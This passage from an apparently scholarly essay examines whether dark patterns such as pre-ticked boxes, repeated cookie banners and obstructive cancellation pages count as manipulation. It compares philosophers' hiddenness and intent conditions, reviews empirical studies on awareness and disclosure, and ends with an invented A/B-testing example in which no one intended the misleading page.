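Whether a design counts as manipulative can depend heavily on which version of the hiddenness condition is used. Consider three common designs: a decline button that says something like "No thanks, I prefer to pay full price", a consent pop-up that returns on every visit until the user agrees, and a pre-ticked box for travel insurance. The table gives the most natural verdict on whether each one manipulates users, assuming the firm chose it on purpose.

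| Account | Guilt-laden decline button | Repeated consent pop-up | Pre-selected option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ware: influence or mechanism hidden | No | No | Yes, for buyers who overlook the box or do not see its effect |
| Bělohrad: intention disguised | No | Only if it looks like a technical fault | Only if it looks like advice |
| Whitfield: intention obscured and deniable | Possibly, if the firm can call it a joke | Yes, if the firm can blame a technical fault | Yes, if the firm can call it a convenience |
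| Pressure on a weakness | Yes, mildly | Yes | No |

The guilt-laden button works like the father in Barnhill's example. It is effective only if users read the wording, and most of them can tell what the firm wants. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden should therefore say that the button is rude, or perhaps unfair, but not manipulative. On the pressure view, the button is manipulative, though the pressure is slight and a user who finds the wording silly may feel none.

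Susser and colleagues discuss a case similar to the repeated pop-up. When drivers tried to log off, Uber's app sent them messages such as "Are you sure you want to go offline?", or told them that they were a few dollars short of an arbitrary earnings target. Drivers might experience this as manipulative, but Susser and colleagues judge that it is not, because it is neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They would consider it manipulative if Uber secretly timed the messages to moments when a driver had bills coming due. By their reasoning, a consent pop-up that simply comes back every time seems not to be manipulative either, because users know that it is wearing them down, if it does.

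Users who refuse cookies and see the banner again the next day, however, may suppose that the site failed to save their answer. If the operator is asking again because it wants a different answer, users can see the banner but not the reason it came back. On Bělohrad's version, this would count as manipulation, at least until users notice that the site always saves a "yes".

The pre-selected option divides the accounts in the other direction. It puts hardly any pressure on buyers, who can untick the box in a second, and it works best on those who do not notice it. Susser and colleagues' judgments about similar cases could support either answer. Uber's app also queued the next ride by default, before the driver had decided whether to go on working. They call this "not an obviously manipulative practice", because drivers probably understand perfectly well what is happening. Yet they find it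 plausible that a cafeteria manipulates customers by placing healthier food at eye level, since this is meant to work outside their awareness. A buyer who notices the pre-ticked box is in much the same position as the Uber drivers, while a buyer who misses it is more like the cafeteria's customers.

Whether a default is hidden thus varies from one user to the next, even though they all see the same page. An account that considers each target separately implies that the same box manipulates a hurried buyer but not a careful one. A standard based on what a reasonable person should expect the design to do gives a single answer for the page, but applying it requires estimating how many buyers overlook the box and how many would have wanted the insurance anyway.

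## Whether people who notice an influence can resist it

Susser and colleagues assume that people who know about an influence can weigh it like any other fact. If they are right, telling users how a manipulative design influences them is an easy remedy.

"Knowing what the design is doing" can mean noticing a design or understanding its purpose, and neither is the same as being able to counteract it. A buyer may notice that the box for travel insurance is already ticked without realising that the airline ticked it to sell more insurance. She can still untick it if she does not want the insurance. A visitor to a website whose cookie banner has no "reject" button may notice that the button is missing and know exactly why, but still accept because refusing takes too long. It is easy to mistake evidence about one of these abilities for evidence about another.

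### How many people spot a dark pattern

*I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 406 people in the UK, recruited online to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants saw ten screens for 10 to 40 seconds each. Nine contained dark patterns adapted from real services. After each screen, participants described any element that might influence them and what they thought the service wanted to achieve with it. The researchers then explained the dark patterns and asked participants to rate, from −2 to 2, how likely each design was to influence them and how acceptable it was.

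Overall, 59% of participants identified at least five of the nine dark patterns, but the rate varied greatly from one design to another. These are six of them:

| Design | Fully identified | Self-rated influence (mean) | Acceptability (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel page: "only 2 rooms left" | 84% | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| Decline button: "No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes" | 71% | −0.85 | −0.22 |
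| Next episode plays automatically | 49% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Flight booking with a confusing opt-out and a pre-selected option | 40% | −0.14 | −0.73 |
| Account closure page that disguises the option to delete | 16% | 0.36 | −1.17 |
| One "I agree" button for terms and advertising cookies | 14% | 0.36 | −0.64 |

These rates probably overstate how often people notice dark patterns in everyday use, because the researchers told participants to look for them. In an earlier study that Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues cite, most respondents failed to recognise dark patterns in mobile apps but did better once they knew some might be present.

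The rates also measure only whether participants identified the element, not whether they understood its purpose. One participant thought a one-sided text about face recognition was a plain explanation of benefits and drawbacks.

Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues conclude that awareness does not enable users to resist. Their survey supports this only weakly, because it recorded participants' predictions about whether they would be influenced, not their actual behavior. Participants who spotted more dark patterns rated themselves slightly less likely to be influenced, with a total rating about 0.6 points lower for each additional pattern on a scale that spans 36 points.

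People with more general awareness did not tend to give lower ratings, but awareness was measured by how strongly they agreed that design can influence "my choices and behaviours". Anyone who strongly agrees with that will expect particular designs to influence them too, so this measure could hardly have shown that awareness protects people.

Still, the ratings suggest that noticing helps against some designs more than others. Participants easily spotted the insulting decline button and the message about hotel rooms, but they rated the button the least influential of the nine designs and the message the second most influential. The difference may be that the message, if true, is a good reason to hurry. Even a person who notices it and suspects the motive does not know whether it is safe to ignore.

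### Experiments that measured choices

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) led a large sample of Americans to believe that they had a subscription to an identity-theft protection service, with their own money at stake, and then let them decline it. According to figures that Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy regulator, 11% accepted the service when shown no dark patterns, 26% when shown mild ones, and 42% when shown aggressive ones. Some participants quit partway through. Counting them as refusals gives rates of 11%, 25% and 37%, which implies that roughly one in eight people shown the aggressive version quit.

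Luguri and Strahilevitz also asked participants about their mood and how free they had felt to refuse, and they report a strong backlash against the aggressive version but not the mild one. These questions measure how people reacted rather than what they recognised, but people can hardly resent a design without noticing something about it. So many participants probably noticed the aggressive design, yet it still got the most acceptances. This does not show that people who noticed it were unable to resist, because those who resented it may mostly be those who refused or quit.

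Acceptance rates are also a weak measure of manipulation because some people may have wanted the service. An experiment for the European Commission, with 7,430 participants in six countries, dealt with this problem. It was part of the *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment* (2023), which is best known for finding at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. *Testing for Manipulation*, by Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, describes the experiment.

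Participants first stated how much money they would want for giving up data protection. They then chose between two entertainment packages that were identical except that one was cheaper and passed their data to a third party. The researchers set the discount below the participant's own figure, so someone who had asked for at least €5 might, for example, see a discount of €3. Taking the cheaper package therefore contradicted the participant's stated preference. A consistent choice earned ten times the reward of an inconsistent one.

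Among participants whom the researchers paid to explain their choice, and who therefore had a reason to think about it, all three dark patterns increased inconsistent choices:

- Hiding information behind a three-dot menu increased them by 25.5% of a standard deviation.
- Messages that played on fear of regret increased them by 12.5%.
- The same messages with a picture chosen to suit the participant's personality increased them by 20.5%.

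Each choice was either consistent or not, so a standard deviation is at most 50 percentage points, and the largest of these effects is at most about 13 points. Participants under time pressure made more inconsistent choices overall, but the dark patterns increased their inconsistency by less, between 8.4% and 11.8% of a standard deviation.

The researchers also tested a protective measure that showed some participants a summary of their choice and required them to confirm it. Some of those who had received the personalised offer also learned that the platform had used their information to tailor it. Neither version reduced inconsistent choices by a statistically significant amount. This is limited evidence against disclosure, because most of these participants only had a chance to reconsider and were not told that the interface was steering them. Even the disclosure about personalisation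 did not explain how the regret messages worked.

In a smaller laboratory experiment with lotteries, Bogliacino and colleagues found that people became more consistent with practice, but less so when they saw similar emotional messages. Highlighting one option did not have the same effect. This agrees with what Farronato and colleagues found, that on cookie banners colour and position matter much less than a missing button.

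Motivation does not seem to solve the problem either. For *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues built a fake video streaming service and asked people to sign up to test it. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, the sample was more than 1,700 people who resembled the US adult population. Each made six privacy choices. The researchers told half to choose the most protective settings throughout, and the others chose as they normally would. Some saw an ordinary interface, and others saw dark patterns such as extra clicks, less protective defaults or repeated requests to reconsider.

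The dark patterns led people to give up more data even when they had been instructed to protect it. The University of Chicago Computer Science's *Designed to Deceive* adds that the instructions gave some protection, though not enough. When participants with instructions made a less protective choice, they failed at the task they had been given, so a real preference for personalised advertising cannot explain it. But the instructions did not warn them that the site would try to steer them, so the experiment tests motivation more than awareness.

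Repeated requests are the most relevant to the hiddenness condition because users will almost certainly notice that a site has asked them the same thing again. Kugler and colleagues found that these requests worked even without other dark patterns. The result may not carry over fully to real services, because a test user who gives in on a fake service loses less than a real subscriber would.

### Disclosing a nudge

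The most direct way to test whether telling people about an influence weakens it is to show two groups the same nudge and tell only one of them about it. In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark", which implies that disclosure should weaken the effect. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications that made this comparison, with 15,855 participants. The studies do not all test the same kind of knowledge, because some disclosures reveal only that a nudge exists, while others reveal its aim, its source or the psychological mechanism.

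Across the 55 results on behaviour, people followed the disclosed nudge slightly more often than the covert one. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23), which is weak evidence that disclosure makes nudges more effective. Two corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, moved the estimate slightly below zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. Results from studies registered in advance averaged only 0.04. Some messages also asked participants to help the researchers, which may have increased compliance for reasons unrelated to transparency. The safer conclusion is that disclosure does not usually weaken these nudges much.

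A further difficulty is that disclosure cannot weaken a nudge that had no effect to begin with. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes an analysis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies, in which the average effect of nudges was statistically indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias. Bruns and colleagues partly address this by looking separately at studies that included a group with no nudge. In those studies, disclosed and covert nudges did not differ significantly. The difficulty is also less serious for defaults, which account for about 88% of their 117 results, because an earlier meta-analysis found that defaults have a considerable, though variable, effect.

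Results on defaults may not apply to a repeated pop-up or a button worded to make users feel guilty. Almost all the experiments also involved hypothetical choices or small stakes. Only two took place in the field, both about food, and disclosure made practically no difference in them.

More than half of the results on behaviour concerned health, food, the environment or helping others, where many participants presumably approved of the goal. A person who learns that a default is meant to encourage donations may take it as a recommendation, but a buyer who learns that an airline pre-ticked the insurance box to make money has less reason to see it that way. Disclosure might therefore work better against dark patterns than against well-meant nudges, although Bruns and colleagues' data are not enough to establish this.

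A default can keep influencing choices after it is disclosed even if people are able to resist it. In most such experiments opting out is presumably easy, and some participants may have read the disclosure, thought about the option and decided to keep it. Susser and colleagues could say that those participants made the decision their own. Others may have skipped the disclosure or stayed with the default out of inertia. To tell these groups apart, researchers would have to record participants' preferences beforehand, as Bogliacino and colleagues did, and check whether they understood the disclosure.

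### When a warning could be enough

A warning can help people who lack the information it gives and can easily act on it. With the pre-ticked insurance box, a clear line next to the total saying that the price includes insurance, with a button to remove it, would probably be enough for most buyers who had overlooked the box and did not want the insurance. The default might still raise sales, but much of the remaining increase could come from people who knew about the insurance and did not mind paying for it.

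Many people wrongly believe that closing a cookie banner rejects cookies. Using a model of users' choices, Farronato and colleagues estimate that banners that show every option, and accept cookies if the user closes them, would be worth $0.60 per user per week compared with current American practice. Correcting false beliefs like this one would add about $0.20, and letting people choose once, in their browser, would add a further $3.70. These figures suggest that false beliefs account for a small part of users' losses from banners. They do not show that disclosure is useless, because most of the $3.70 comes from the time people would save by not answering banners.

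Other designs still obstruct people who understand them. A visitor who knows why the "reject" button is missing still has to open the settings, which in Farronato and colleagues' experiment increased the time a banner took by more than half. If a site makes agreement a condition of entry, a visitor who understands the terms can still only agree or leave. Telling visitors that a pop-up will keep appearing until they agree would not make it any less tiring. In these cases the remedy has to change the design, by adding a refusal button, asking for each consent separately or making the site remember a "no".

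*All in one stroke?* (2021), which draws on the same survey of 406 people, instead divides dark patterns by whether people find them acceptable. It recommends eliminating the unacceptable ones and suggests that raising awareness may suit the acceptable ones. Acceptability is a poor guide to where awareness will work, though it may be a reasonable guide to which bans the public would support. Participants found automatic playback the most acceptable of the nine designs and also the most influential. Someone who likes automatic playback but regularly watches for longer than intended would probably be helped more by a pause between episodes than by a notice about how the feature works.

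Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues also point out that users get used to warnings and stop paying attention to them, and with dark patterns on nearly every popular service, users would see a great many.

The hotel message is harder to deal with, because a ban on all such messages would also remove accurate ones, and a traveller may want to know that only two rooms are left. A general warning that websites use scarcity to sell rooms would not tell the traveller whether this message is true, so a rule requiring such messages to be accurate would probably help more.

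## Whether manipulation must be intended

Warnings and design rules deal with what an interface does to its users, but many writers hold that whether it manipulates them also depends on what someone intended. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two versions of this intent condition. The general version requires only that a manipulator be able to form intentions and act on them, while the specific version requires an intention with a particular content. A designer who copies a cookie banner without thinking meets the general condition, since copying is an intentional act. So anyone who denies that this designer manipulates users needs a specific condition.

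### What a manipulator might intend

Iago intends to turn Othello against Desdemona, to do so with misleading evidence, to keep his plan secret, and to ruin Othello. These are separate intentions, and most manipulators have only some of them.

Of the intentions that manipulation might require, an intention to harm is the easiest to rule out. A school cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level means the pupils well, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the benefits of such nudges do not settle whether they are wrongfully manipulative. An intention to hide the influence is almost as easy to rule out, since a nagging child can manipulate without hiding anything.

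It is much more plausible that manipulation requires an intention to influence the target's choice. In Gorin's case, a colleague drinks in front of a recovering alcoholic, hoping to cause a relapse. If the colleague instead knew nothing about the alcoholism and ordered wine at office dinners, the relapse might still follow, but the colleague would not have manipulated anyone.

Most of the dispute is about whether a manipulator must intend to influence a choice through a flaw in how the person decides, such as a false belief, an irrelevant fear or a moment of weakness. Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the cafeteria manager has no such intention. The manager wants the pupils to eat salad, and at most accepts as a side effect that they take it for no good reason. Klenk thinks the manager would be no more manipulative if he also wanted them to choose on poor grounds.

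Whitfield's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, requires that manipulators be trying to get people to want or do something other than what the manipulators believe those people already want. The definition is awkward for online services, because under it a firm that honestly believed its customers wanted to stay could not manipulate them into staying.

### From purpose to indifference

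Criminal lawyers grade mental states by how closely they connect a person to a result. Suppose a designer moves the "reject" button on a cookie banner to a settings page, and many visitors accept cookies because they do not realise that they can refuse. The designer's attitude to this result could be any of the following:

- Purpose: the designer moves the button in order to cause the misunderstanding.
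- Knowledge: the designer moves it to save space on small screens, but is practically certain that many visitors will misunderstand.
- Recklessness: the designer is aware of a serious risk that they will, and goes ahead without a good reason.
- Negligence: the designer never thinks of the risk, although a reasonable designer would have.

Indifference does not fit neatly on this scale because it depends on what would have changed the designer's mind, while the other grades depend largely on what the designer foresaw. A designer is indifferent if they would have moved the button regardless of how the move affected visitors' understanding, whether or not that effect was foreseeable.

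A person can also have one attitude toward the choice others make and another toward how they come to make it. The cafeteria manager aims to get pupils to eat salad, and knows that they will do so without having thought about it. So there is no single answer to whether he intended the influence, and much of the disagreement about intent is over which combination of attitudes is enough for manipulation.

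### The case for a strong condition

The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulators as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones while knowing they are bad. A salesman who believes his own pitch does not fit this description, even if his reasons are bad.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) extends the idea to cases such as temptation, in which the manipulator may offer no reasons at all. On this account, an influencer acts manipulatively if and only if they intend to lead someone astray, which means moving that person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the influencer considers ideal for them. If Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant and it is Gretel's turn, Hansel manipulates her by sulking so that she will give his wishes more weight than he knows they deserve. If he had lost track and sincerely believed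 it was his turn, the same sulk would presumably not be manipulative.

The main argument for this condition is that the same technique can be manipulative or harmless. Someone may describe starving children in vivid detail so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight. A psychologist may use conditioning to help patients want what they already believe they have reason to want. Other people use the same techniques to lead their targets astray, so a list of techniques cannot distinguish manipulation from harmless influence. Noggle distinguishes them by whether the influencer means to lead the target astray.

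Noggle prefers the influencer's standard for the ideal to an objective one or the target's own, for two reasons. The influencer's standard preserves a parallel with lying, since people lie when they say something they believe is false, even if it happens to be true. It also means that people can always tell whether they are acting manipulatively, and Noggle thinks it makes little sense to prohibit conduct that people cannot recognise in themselves.

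An intent condition also separates manipulation from accidental influence. Klenk points out that if successfully hidden influence were enough for manipulation, people could manipulate others without intending to, which seems wrong to him.

Intent also seems to explain blame. Jongepier and Klenk quote an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron in which someone apologises for manipulating a person but adds that they did not mean to and did not realise they were doing it. The apology sounds strange, much like an apology for lying by accident.

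These arguments support some kind of intent condition, but not necessarily one as strong as Noggle's. People blame each other for recklessness and carelessness too, so the fact that manipulators deserve blame does not show that they intend to lead anyone astray. Laws against careless driving make sense even though careless drivers often do not notice their carelessness. Such laws are partly meant to make them check. And the apology sounds less strange after a friend has pointed out a pattern in someone's behaviour, when it is natural to say "I didn't realise how manipulative I was being."

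The argument from techniques does not cover people who have no view about what the target ought to think or feel. A fundraiser might show pictures of starving children only because they bring in the most money. If she has never considered how sad a donor should feel, she does not intend to move donors towards or away from that ideal. On Noggle's account, she is therefore not manipulating them, although her attitude is very different from that of someone who wants donors to see how serious the famine is.

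The strong condition is also hard to apply. Noggle notes that to find out whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, one has to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and how Smith expects to change that. He concludes that it is better to encourage people to examine their own intentions than to set up a system of blame or punishment. A regulator would face the same difficulty, because it usually knows a firm's staff only through their documents and their product.

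### Reckless salesmen, lavish gifts and sulking children

Baron thinks the strong condition is too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron holds that people can manipulate others when they aim to get their way and show "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal".

Suppose a gym salesman needs one more signature this month. He mentions a visitor's tired appearance, then her approaching birthday, then a friend of hers who has already joined, and stops when she reaches for the pen. Everything he says is true. He does not want her to reason badly, and would be just as pleased if she joined for excellent reasons. But he gives no thought to whether his remarks are reasons to join, though he could easily see that they might mislead her. Under Noggle's condition he probably would not count as manipulating her, but under Baron's he would. Baron's answer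 seems closer to what most people would say.

Ware's definition similarly combines an aim with a weaker condition. As Noggle summarises it, manipulators shape their targets' alternatives to make the choice they want more likely, and a moral agent in their position would normally be morally responsible for all the results. People can be responsible for results they never intended, so the definition may cover the salesman too.

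Baron also holds that manipulators need not be aware of having the aim. The philosopher Kate Manne supports a similar view with an example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a woman named Joan. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention, and the gifts make them feel guilty. In Manne's telling, it is plausible both that Joan is manipulatively trying to make them feel guilty and that she does not consciously intend to. Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even when they consciously intend not to. For example, a father who has resolved to stop making his children feel guilty might still sigh over the phone whenever they cancel a visit.

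A theory that requires complicated intentions also has trouble explaining manipulation by young children. A three-year-old who wants an ice cream may have learned that crying works, but she probably has no idea that it makes her parents give her wishes too much weight. People still call such behaviour manipulative. A similar problem arises with adults who manipulate out of habit. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, describes the manipulative behaviour of some patients with personality disorders as an integral part of how they deal with other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that childhood or a disorder may make a person less blameworthy, but describes it as counterintuitive to say that these people cannot act manipulatively at all.

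The example of habit is weaker than the example of the child, because a habitual act can still be intentional. Experienced drivers change gear intentionally without thinking about it. A habitual manipulator may likewise intend each manipulative act while giving it little thought.

### The reply that this is not manipulation

Defenders of the strong condition can deny that these people manipulate anyone. Noggle says this about most sulking children, who often sincerely believe that their wishes matter more than other people's. To call such a child manipulative makes no more sense, in Noggle's view, than to call someone a liar for saying what they honestly but wrongly believe. Noggle applies the same reasoning to a racist who stirs up racial fears that he himself considers justified, and to an advertiser who sincerely believes in the advertisement. (The philosopher Gillian Brock had suggested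 the sincere advertiser as a counterexample.)

Noggle still considers such conduct unacceptable. The sincere racist may well be worse than someone who only pretends to be racist, but his vice is racism rather than manipulation, and it calls for refutation and education. This distinction is an advantage of the reply, because "manipulative" is a more useful criticism if it does not cover every objectionable way of influencing people.

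The reply works best when the influencer has a definite but mistaken view of what the target should believe or feel. It works less well for the three-year-old, who may have no view about how much her wishes ought to count, and for people whose view is correct. Suppose an employee who deserves a promotion sulks for weeks until his manager gives in. He wants her to give his claim its proper weight, so he does not seem to be leading her astray, yet his colleagues could reasonably call the sulking manipulative. Noggle could answer that the employee wants his manager to act on her discomfort rather than on the merits of his case. But the employee may not have thought about that at all, and may sulk because it has worked before.

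A better reply in Joan's case is that she does intend to make her relatives feel guilty, but unconsciously. This would be plausible if her gifts became more lavish whenever a relative stopped calling, and if she were annoyed when a gift produced only thanks. Another woman might give the same presents and cause the same guilt, but be horrified to learn of it. Few people would say that she manipulates her family. The difference between the two women is what they want, so Joan's case does not show that manipulation can be unintended. It does count against Noggle's claim that people can always tell when they are acting manipulatively.

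Manipulation therefore seems to require an aim of influencing the target, at least when one person manipulates another, though the aim may be unconscious. Joan, the three-year-old and the salesman all want something from the people they influence, but they don't have to want those people to reason badly.

### Klenk's account

If manipulators need not intend a faulty route, something else has to distinguish them from people who persuade. Klenk's proposal is that manipulators lack a concern that persuaders have. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk defines manipulative action by two conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

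1. The manipulator aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The manipulator disregards whether the method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A car salesman tells a buyer to imagine what the buyer's colleagues will think when they see him in the car. The salesman wants the buyer to choose the more expensive model, which meets the first condition. He appeals to pride because it works, and would have done so even if the appeal had shown the buyer no reason to spend more, which meets the second. He can meet both conditions without consciously reasoning this way.

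The second condition concerns the method, not the outcome. The salesman may sincerely believe that the expensive model suits the buyer best, but he still manipulates the buyer if he does not care whether the appeal to pride helps the buyer see why it does. Similarly, parents may have excellent reasons for putting a small child to bed and still manipulate the child by choosing whatever gets the child upstairs.

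"Revealing reasons" covers more than giving arguments. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk counts anything that makes people more likely to act on reasons because they recognise those reasons, so a picture or a display of emotion can qualify. The fundraiser's photographs could therefore reveal a reason to give. On this account, she is manipulative because she would have used them even if they had not revealed one.

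The account handles many of the cases that trouble the strong condition. Joan, the sulking employee and the gym's salesman all use what works. The account also covers an example that Klenk takes from Gorin, in which a politician gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment. She does not care about the environment and argues well only because it wins votes. The voters end up with reasonable beliefs, so it is hard to say that she has led them astray. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. A bullshitter, unlike a liar, does not care whether what he says is true.

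Klenk identifies manipulation in practice by asking what the influencer would have done in other circumstances. Would the makers of the meditation app Headspace have sent the same notifications even if the notifications had revealed no reason to meditate? If they would have, because the notifications keep people using the app, the notifications are manipulative. (Klenk's text gives this verdict for the answer "no", but that must be a slip, since the definition requires the opposite.) A firm's records of what it tested and what it rejected could help answer the question, but will not always settle it.

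Klenk originally called this attitude "careless". *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) replaces the word with "indifferent", because "careless" too often suggested someone lazy. Many manipulators, such as Iago, plan their influence with great care but are indifferent to whether it reveals reasons.

The later version also changes the first condition, so that Klenk now requires a purpose only in the sense of a function, which need not be anyone's intention. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), an earlier post in the same series, distinguishes accidental influence from influence that is unintended but not accidental. Klenk's example is a page that makes a subscription hard to cancel. Its function is to lock users in, which explains its design even if no individual intended that. The change lets the account cover automated systems, but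 the account no longer requires the aim that Joan and the three-year-old share.

### Does the account include innocent influence?

Suppose a cyclist is about to hit a pedestrian, and a bystander shouts "Jump!" because that is the quickest way to get the pedestrian out of the road. The bystander would have shouted even if the pedestrian had jumped from reflex and understood nothing. This seems to be manipulation on Klenk's definition. Klenk could answer that a shout reveals a reason because it signals danger. But the bystander did not shout in order to reveal a reason, and the same answer would clear the politician, whose arguments also reveal reasons.

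Klenk's own example of innocent influence has a similar problem. According to Klenk, a marketer who puts up a poster describing the actual benefits of a new medicine is not manipulative if the marketer chose the poster because it informs passers-by. This holds even if the marketer does not care about their goals. But most marketers presumably choose a factual poster because they expect it to sell, and would switch to a picture of a happy family if that sold better. If the politician who uses good arguments is manipulative, so is a marketer who uses accurate facts for this reason. One of two identical posters could then be manipulative and the other not, depending on what each marketer would have done if the facts had been less persuasive.

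Klenk's earlier version of the account, which uses "negligence" as a technical term, may count even more cases as manipulation. It tests whether the influencer would have switched methods if the chosen one had not revealed reasons, and whether the method does reveal reasons. Under Klenk's formula, failing either test is enough for manipulation, but the surrounding text suggests that manipulators fail both. If one failure is enough, a teacher who tries hard to explain something but only confuses the class has manipulated the pupils. If both failures are required, the politician manipulates no one, because her arguments do reveal reasons. The later definition avoids this problem because it depends only on the influencer's attitude.

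Klenk accepts that the account makes a great many economic transactions manipulative, since sellers seldom aim to reveal the buyer's reasons, but replies that "manipulative" need not mean "wrong". In Klenk's view, manipulation is wrong when the context calls for persuasion, and relationships between lovers or between parents and young children may not call for it.

This reply is consistent, but it relies mostly on a theory of when people owe each other persuasion. It also takes "manipulation" further from its ordinary use as a criticism. That would be a considerable problem for a law that simply bans manipulative interfaces. Almost any shop window or advertising slogan would fit the definition, so the law would need a further test to decide which cases to prohibit. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk acknowledges a related difficulty, that the account might classify too many generative AI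 systems as manipulative.

Indifference seems more useful as an explanation of what is wrong with some influence than as a complete definition of manipulation. An influencer's indifference is grounds for serious criticism when the method already exploits a weakness or obstructs a choice, but it hardly matters when the method is an accurate poster.

### A copied cancellation page

Suppose a designer at a streaming service hears that a competitor's cancellations fell after it introduced a new cancellation page. The page takes subscribers through four screens, each with a bright button that keeps the subscription and a grey link that continues the cancellation. The designer copies the page without asking why it works. Some subscribers who meant to leave press the bright button by mistake, and others give up halfway.

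She wants fewer people to cancel, so she has the aim that Noggle, Baron and Klenk all require in some form. Whether she counts as manipulating them depends on her attitude to how the page achieves that aim.

| Grade | The designer's attitude | Noggle | Baron | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wants subscribers to get confused or give up | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Knowledge | She is sure that many will, but wants only the lower cancellation rate | Unclear | Manipulative | Manipulative |
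| Recklessness | She suspects that they might, and does not check | Probably not | Manipulative | Manipulative, if checking would have made no difference to her |
| Negligence | It never occurs to her, though it should have | Not manipulative | Probably not | Depends on what she would have done had she known |
| Indifference | She would have used the page however it worked | Not enough by itself | Manipulative, if she was aware of the risk | Manipulative |

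A designer who has not asked why the page works can hardly have the first two attitudes, unless she already knows the answer. On Noggle's account, it is unclear whether knowledge is enough for manipulation, because people do not always intend what they foresee, as when a dentist foresees pain. Still, the designer would have a weak defence if she said she was certain the page would confuse people but was interested only in the figures. If the strong condition excuses her on that ground, this is a reason to reject it.

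Whether she was negligent or indifferent depends on what she would have done had she known what the page does. If she would have dropped it at once, she was negligent, and it seems too harsh to say that she manipulated anyone, although the subscribers still have good reason to complain. If she would have kept it, she was indifferent all along. Her response to the first complaints is some evidence of which she was, and if she keeps the page after reading them, she can no longer claim that she didn't know what it does.

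A different designer might copy the page only to meet a Friday deadline. He does not want to reduce cancellations and would have copied a one-click page just as readily if the competitor had used one. Because he does not aim to influence subscribers, he does not manipulate them under Noggle's account, Baron's account or Klenk's original definition, even if he does not care how they decide.

Klenk's later version makes this case harder, because the page may still have the function of locking subscribers in. That function explains why the competitor built the page, but not why this designer copied it. It could also explain why his employer keeps the page after noticing that fewer people cancel. The page arguably becomes manipulative once the firm keeps it for that effect, even though the designer never manipulated anyone.

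## Interfaces that no one designed to manipulate

A firm can also end up with a misleading page that nobody copied or planned. Many online services choose their designs by A/B testing, in which the firm shows each visitor one of two versions of a page at random. It measures what share of each group does what it wants, such as buying something, and keeps the version with the higher share. Because chance decides who sees which version, a difference too large to be luck must come from the pages.

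Software can automatically assemble hundreds of versions of an interface from lists of headlines, pictures and button positions. It can then send more visitors to the versions that are doing well and drop the others, without anyone looking at the winning version. It can also pick different versions for different kinds of visitors. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, calls such systems adaptive choice architectures and observes that algorithms increasingly determine the options people choose from.

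*Dark Patterns Past Present and Future* (Narayanan 2020) traces dark patterns to three decades-old trends: deceptive practices in retail, nudging in research and public policy, and "growth hacking" among designers. Growth hackers test many changes quickly and keep whatever brings in more users or sales. A firm that works this way can arrive at an old retail trick without anyone there having thought of it.

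### An invented example

Suppose a recipe app sells a yearly subscription for €60. (The app and all its figures are invented.) The payment page has a photo of a meal, the price "€5 a month", a line reading "billed once a year (€60)", and a button. A manager asks for more sales. An engineer sets up software to test two small changes: a larger photo, and moving the billing line from above the button to below it. That makes four pages, and the software shows each one to 20,000 visitors. They buy this many subscriptions:

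| | Billing line above the button | Billing line below the button |
|---|---|---|
| Small photo (the original size) | 600 (3.0%) | 620 (3.1%) |
| Large photo | 640 (3.2%) | 760 (3.8%) |

The page with both changes wins easily. If the effects of the two changes had just added up, it would have sold about 660 subscriptions. Two equally good pages would differ by 160 sales or more only about once in 100,000 tests, so the software switches everyone to the winner. With 100,000 visitors a month, sales rise from about 3,000 to 3,800, which brings in an extra €48,000.

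The winning version sells more because of how it looks on a phone. The large photo pushes the button down and the billing line below it off the screen. Visitors see "€5 a month" and a button, and some assume they are paying €5 for one month. A perfectly rational buyer would scroll down before paying, so the page relies on a bias. Neither change has this effect alone, and nobody at the firm has opened the page on a phone.

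The sales figures cannot show the problem, because they include mistaken purchases. Suppose that 190 of the winning page's 760 buyers thought they were buying a single month, compared with 10 of the original page's 600. Then 570 people knowingly bought a year's subscription from the winning page and 590 from the original, so the two pages are about equally good at selling to people who understand the offer.

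Some weeks later, about 200 buyers a month are asking for refunds. The firm grants them, which costs €12,000, and keeps the page because it still brings in €36,000 a month more than the old one.

### Who intended what

The engineer wanted to find out which page sold best. He chose both changes, but he did not combine them to hide the billing line. He would presumably have fixed the page if he had seen it on a phone, so he was at worst negligent.

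The manager wanted more sales and did not say how to get them. If she had already seen a page that confused people win a test, setting the same target again without any check would be reckless. Otherwise, she was no more at fault than the engineer.

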